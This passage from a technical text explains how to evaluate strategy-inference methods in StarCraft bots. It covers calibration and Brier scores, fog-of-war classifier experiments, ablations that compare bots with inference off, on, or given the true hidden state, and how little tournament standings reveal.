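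Suppose, as an invented example, that 72 of 100 opponents go for Mutalisks and 28 attack early. A program that always predicts Mutalisks is right 72% of the time. A second program catches 20 of the 28 early attacks but raises 24 false alarms, so it is right only 68% of the time, although it is the only one that ever warns of an attack. A fairer measure averages a program's accuracy on each strategy, which gives 50% for the first program and 69% for the second.

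### Scoring the probabilities

A player who needs only a 12% chance of Dark Templar to justify building detection has little use for the program's top guess. What matters is whether the probabilities are right. A program is calibrated if the events to which it gives a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. To check this, a researcher groups the held-out games by the program's forecast and counts what happened in each group. Here are invented results for 200 games:

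| Forecast of Dark Templar | Games | Games with Dark Templar | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 30% | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| 90% | 40 | 26 | 65% |

The top guess is right in 148 of the 200 games, or 74%, but a player who trusts the 5% forecast skips detection when the real risk is 20%. With the win rates from the previous section, that player wins about 45 of the 100 games with that forecast, compared with 50 with detection. The overconfident 90% forecasts don't change this decision, since the player should also build detection at the real risk of 65%.

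The researcher can repair the program by replacing 5% with 20% and 90% with 65%, and should then check the repair on new games. The repair does not change any of the top guesses, so the accuracy stays at 74% and reflects neither the fault nor the repair.

The Brier score does reflect the change. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the opponent went for Dark Templar and 0 if not, and lower is better. A 5% forecast has a squared error of 0.95², or 0.90, if Dark Templar come and 0.0025 if they don't. The original program scores 0.212 and the repaired one 0.189. Always forecasting 32%, the overall share of Dark Templar, scores 0.218, so the original forecasts were hardly better than forecasts made without scouting. That constant forecast is also perfectly calibrated, so a calibration table alone is not enough to test the inference.

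Another common choice is the logarithmic score, which ROA-Star used as its measure of error during training. It penalizes confident errors much more severely. A program gets an infinite penalty if it gives the truth a probability of zero, as the build-tree model would whenever an opponent's buildings were not on its list.

Researchers have more often turned probabilities back into yes-or-no answers. Synnaeve and colleagues scored the defogger by F1 and picked the cut-off that gave the best F1 on a separate set of games. F1 weights a missed unit and a false alarm equally, but in the earlier example a missed Dark Templar opening lost 45 percentage points and a false alarm lost 6. Synnaeve and colleagues also left out the first three minutes of each game and everything after the eleventh, so their scores don't cover the earliest attacks.

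### Real fog instead of deleted sightings

Weber and Mateas, and later Synnaeve and Bessière, simulated the fog of war by deleting sightings at random, and both pairs found that their methods still worked fairly well. Cho and colleagues instead recorded what each player had actually seen, using a program that reran each replay in StarCraft at about eight times normal speed and joined the game as an observer.

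For each player's view, they recorded when the first two or three units or buildings of each type came into sight, with zero for those never seen. If a scout reaches the enemy base at 86 seconds, the nexus is recorded at 86 seconds, even though it has been there since the start.

This test used the same Protoss mirror games and labels as the earlier test of hand-written rules. A separate classifier for each moment of the game predicted the label from what the player had seen so far. Cho and colleagues tried four kinds of classifier, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, worked best. They used leave-one-out testing, in which the program trains on every example except one, predicts that one, and repeats this for every example.

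| Source of the games | Replays | Many gateways | Observers | Dark Templar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranking humans, from a Korean replay site | 369 | 37.5% | 48.2% | 14.3% |
| Bots, from the AIIDE and CIG competitions | 178 | 63.3% | 10.4% | 26.3% |
| Humans against the bot Xelnaga | 49 | 18.6% | 76.7% | 4.7% |

Each of the first two sources gave two examples per replay, one for each player. In the third, the program predicted only the human's strategy. The results for the random forest were:

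| Games | Time | No fog | Real fog | Always guessing the commonest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human against human | 250 s | 68% | 56% | 48% |
| Human against human | 500 s | 91% | 67% | 48% |
| Bot against bot | 250 s | 82% | 67% | 63% |
| Bot against bot | 500 s | 91% | 73% | 63% |
| Human against Xelnaga | 250 s | 70% | 72% | 77% |
| Human against Xelnaga | 500 s | 77% | 72% | 77% |

In the human games, fog lowered the classifier's accuracy by 12 percentage points at 250 seconds and by 23 at 500. Randomly deleting observations at a fixed rate would not reproduce this pattern, because real scouts tend to die before the late buildings go up.

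At 500 seconds, the classifier was more accurate for bots (73%) than for humans (67%). Under fog, however, it beat always guessing the most common strategy by 19 points for humans and only 10 for bots. Even the 10-point gain may be an overestimate, because leave-one-out testing keeps the same bot's other games in the training data, and a bot with a fixed script plays nearly the same game each time.

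Scouts in the bot games survived longer on average, because some bots had no way to kill them, but their owners still learned less.

In human games under fog, the hand-written rules were right only 42% of the time at 350 seconds, although most players had committed to a build order by then. The classifiers were more accurate until about 450 seconds, when the rules overtook them. Cho and colleagues conclude that the classifiers' lead was larger without fog, but in their figures for 250 and 500 seconds, that is true only of human games at 500.

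No classifier beat the constant guess in the Xelnaga games. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the humans changing plans during the game, which their early buildings did not reveal. The sample is also very small. The published percentages fit 43 games better than the 49 listed, so a single game changes the accuracy by more than two points. By 500 seconds, the rules were more accurate than the forest here, at 78% under fog, probably because they needed no training examples.

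### The same bot with inference on, off and replaced by the truth

A bot's own records cannot show whether recognising its opponent's plan helps it win. The Zerg bot Microwave labels its opponents' plans in the same way as Steamhammer. Its files from the 2023 AIIDE competition cover 200 games against the Protoss bot Stardust. Microwave won 6 of the 151 games in which it named Stardust's plan and 21 of the 49 in which it could not. Naming the plan is very unlikely to have caused the losses. All 27 wins came from the same early Zergling attack, which may have decided many games before there was a plan to recognise.

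To find out what causes what, a researcher needs an ablation, a test that changes one part of a system and leaves the rest alone. For inference, this takes three versions of the same bot, playing the same opponents on the same maps:

- With inference off, the bot decides from what it sees and remembers.
- With inference on, the same rules also receive the estimates.
- With the truth, the same rules receive the real hidden units and buildings, which BWAPI can supply if the researcher turns on its perfect-information flag.

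The gap between the third version and the first is roughly the most this bot can gain from better knowledge. If there is no gap, better inference won't help until the bot has better responses. If the gap is large and the second version closes little of it, the estimates are probably the problem.

The defogger experiment used this design. When only production used the extra information, the five-second forecast added five points, as many as the truth did. When army movement used it too, the truth added 11 points and the forecast added none. Without the third version, which was given the truth, the researcher could not have told whether the forecast was inadequate in the second case or the bot had no use for the information.

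Synnaeve and colleagues separately reported the games in which their bot built up its economy first, against four Terran opponents. In those games, production improved from 59% to 63% with the forecast and to 64% with the truth. Because these games are part of the full set, they don't provide independent confirmation.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in win rate from 61% to 66%, a researcher needs about 1,450 games with each version. Synnaeve and colleagues played 1,820 games. Weber and colleagues played 36 with each version of EISBot. They point out that the version with fitted particles won 67% of its games against Overmind, the winner of the 2010 AIIDE competition, while the other versions averaged 50%. Each version played Overmind only six times, so the difference is between four wins and an average of three.

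Uriarte and Ontañón (2017), in *Single Believe State Generation for Handling Partial Observability with MCTS in StarCraft*, tested a very simple kind of inference in the Terran bot Nova. A search program moved Nova's army by simulating many possible continuations of the game and choosing the moves that turned out best. The simulations needed a guess about the enemy's units, so the program assumed each one was still where Nova last saw it. If that place came into view and the unit was gone, the program assumed it had moved to the nearest hidden spot. It also assumed the enemy had any building that the tech tree required.

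Nova played 100 games per scenario against StarCraft's built-in opponent. It lost most of its games when it used only the units in view, but with the simple guess it did about as well as with the fog switched off. The test could hardly have shown a benefit from more elaborate inference, because the opponent was too weak. With the simple guess, Nova lost no games, and the few it didn't win were draws in which it could not find the last enemy units. The version that lost had no memory, unlike most competition bots, so most of the gap probably measures the value of remembering. A test of inference should use as its baseline a bot that remembers what it saw and applies the tech tree.

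The version of the bot that receives the true information should keep scouting as before, or it may lose the benefit of distracting the opponent with its scouts, as the all-seeing EISBot probably did. The rules of the version being tested also need some tuning for the new information, or the researcher will underestimate how much the information helps.

Gehring, Ju and colleagues (2018), in *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft*, addressed strategy more directly. Their Zerg bot, CherryPi, had 25 fixed build orders. Every five seconds, a neural network received the counts of enemy units and the bot's own units and resources, and estimated the chance of winning with each build order. The bot switched when another build order's estimated chance was at least one percentage point higher. The network trained on 2.8 million games with random switches, then on games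 in which it made most of the choices itself.

Some versions also trained the network to predict the opponent's true unit counts, to teach it to infer what it couldn't see. Other versions differed in whether the input included units that had gone back into the fog.

| Version | Bots met in training | Newer Locutus | Newer McRave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching | 79% | 39% | 56% |
| Switching, visible units only | 88% | 64% | 71% |
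| The same, also trained to predict hidden units | 88% | 58% | 72% |
| Switching, remembered units too | 89% | 59% | 69% |
| The same, also trained to predict hidden units | 89% | 60% | 73% |

Locutus and McRave are Protoss bots, and the network had trained against other versions of both. Switching build orders clearly helped, even against the versions the network had not faced in training. Training the network to predict hidden units made no difference distinguishable from the noise, which was several points in the last two columns. In two sample games its predictions closely matched the true counts, so the network seems to have learned to predict hidden units without this helping the bot.

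However, the first row does not isolate the effect of inference. The network also saw the clock and the bot's own army, so it might have gained just by switching to a stronger late-game build at the right time. A version with the enemy counts blanked out would have separated the effect of inference from the effect of timing. Justesen and Risi ran that version of their own network, but for only 100 games. CherryPi also kept its first build order for six minutes unless it detected a rush, so the experiment hardly tests the early decisions that most of the Bayesian work is about.

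The main Bayesian models have even less evidence behind them. According to *Multi-scale Bayesian modeling for RTS games*, Synnaeve and Bessière evaluated each of their models separately; Hostetler and colleagues tested theirs on replays. Neither group compared wins with and without the estimates.

### Tournament results

Synnaeve's Protoss bot, BroodwarBotQ, entered four of the early competitions. The 2011 and 2012 results below are win rates, mostly from Ontañón and colleagues.

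| Competition | Winner | BroodwarBotQ |
|---|---|---|
| CIG 2011, first round | Xelnaga, 62.5% (in BroodwarBotQ's group) | 57.5% |
| CIG 2011, final | Skynet, 86.7% | 3.3% |
| AIIDE 2011 | Skynet, 88.9% | 32.8% |
| CIG 2012 | Skynet, 78.3% | outside the top five |
| AIIDE 2012 | Skynet, 84.4% | 59.1%, fourth of ten |

These numbers are almost no evidence of whether Bayesian inference helps. Ontañón and colleagues found that BroodwarBotQ read its build order from a script, so recognising an opponent's opening could change little of what it built. Its win rate at AIIDE nearly doubled in a year, but 67 of its 242 losses in 2011 were crashes. Crashes by its opponents probably also account for some of its first-round success at CIG 2011. Another bot in its group, Protoss Beast Jelly, crashed in 17 of its 40 games, and each crash counted as a win for the opponent. Xelnaga, which won the group,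 crashed in 12 games and won 25 of the other 28.

A bot's tournament result depends as much on its opponents as on the bot itself. BTHAI hardly changed between the 2011 and 2012 CIG competitions, yet its win rate fell from 57.5% in its 2011 group to about 20% in 2012, when it finished last. At AIIDE 2011, Skynet beat UAlbertaBot in 26 of 30 games, UAlbertaBot beat AIUR in 29, and AIUR beat Skynet in 19, so adding a few more bots like AIUR could have changed the winner.

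Bots could win without inferring their opponents' strategies. Ontañón and colleagues grouped the openings in the 2011 and 2012 AIIDE replays and found that the top three bots did not adapt their openings to individual opponents. Skynet changed its opening only against Terran. On a website where bots played one another continuously, two newcomers, KillerBot and Ximp, reached the top with fixed strategies that no other bot could counter. To beat them, a bot would have needed a counter-strategy as well as the ability to recognise what they were doing.

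Later tournament results have the same limits. The scripted SAIDA won AIIDE in 2018. In 2019, Locutus finished first with a 90.2% win rate and PurpleWave second with 88.9% (Churchill and Kelly, *2019 AIIDE Starcraft AI Competition Report and Results*). PurpleWave chose its strategies from what it had recorded about each opponent, but the 1.3-point gap could come from any difference between the two bots. In 2023, PurpleWave finished third with 57.7%, behind BananaBrain (84.5%) and Stardust (83.4%), according to Scott's *AIIDE 2023*. Stardust finished behind BananaBrain despite winning 52% of their games against each other. Its share of those games ranged from 14% on one map to 86% on another, so a different choice of maps could have reversed the top two.

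*StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, by Čertický, Churchill and colleagues, describes three annual competitions, AIIDE, CIG (now called CoG) and the Student StarCraft AI Tournament (SSCAIT). LetaBot won SSCAIT in 2017. Gehring and colleagues got most of their opponents from SSCAIT's public ladder, which is a better way to use a competition for testing whether inference helps than reading its standings. The AIIDE contest ran again in 2024, and its *Call for StarCraft AI Competition* announces the eighteenth for 2026, listing opponent modelling among the techniques the organisers hope to promote.

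A researcher could turn such an event into a proper ablation. The AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition allows only one entry per author, so nobody can enter the same bot with inference on and off. But it publishes every entry's source code, so the researcher can rerun a past year's field locally with the three versions of one bot added, for as many rounds as the comparison needs. Each version should start with empty learning files, or the researcher should turn off learning for every bot. Otherwise the opponents will adapt to each version differently, and the results will reflect their learning as well as the bot's inference.
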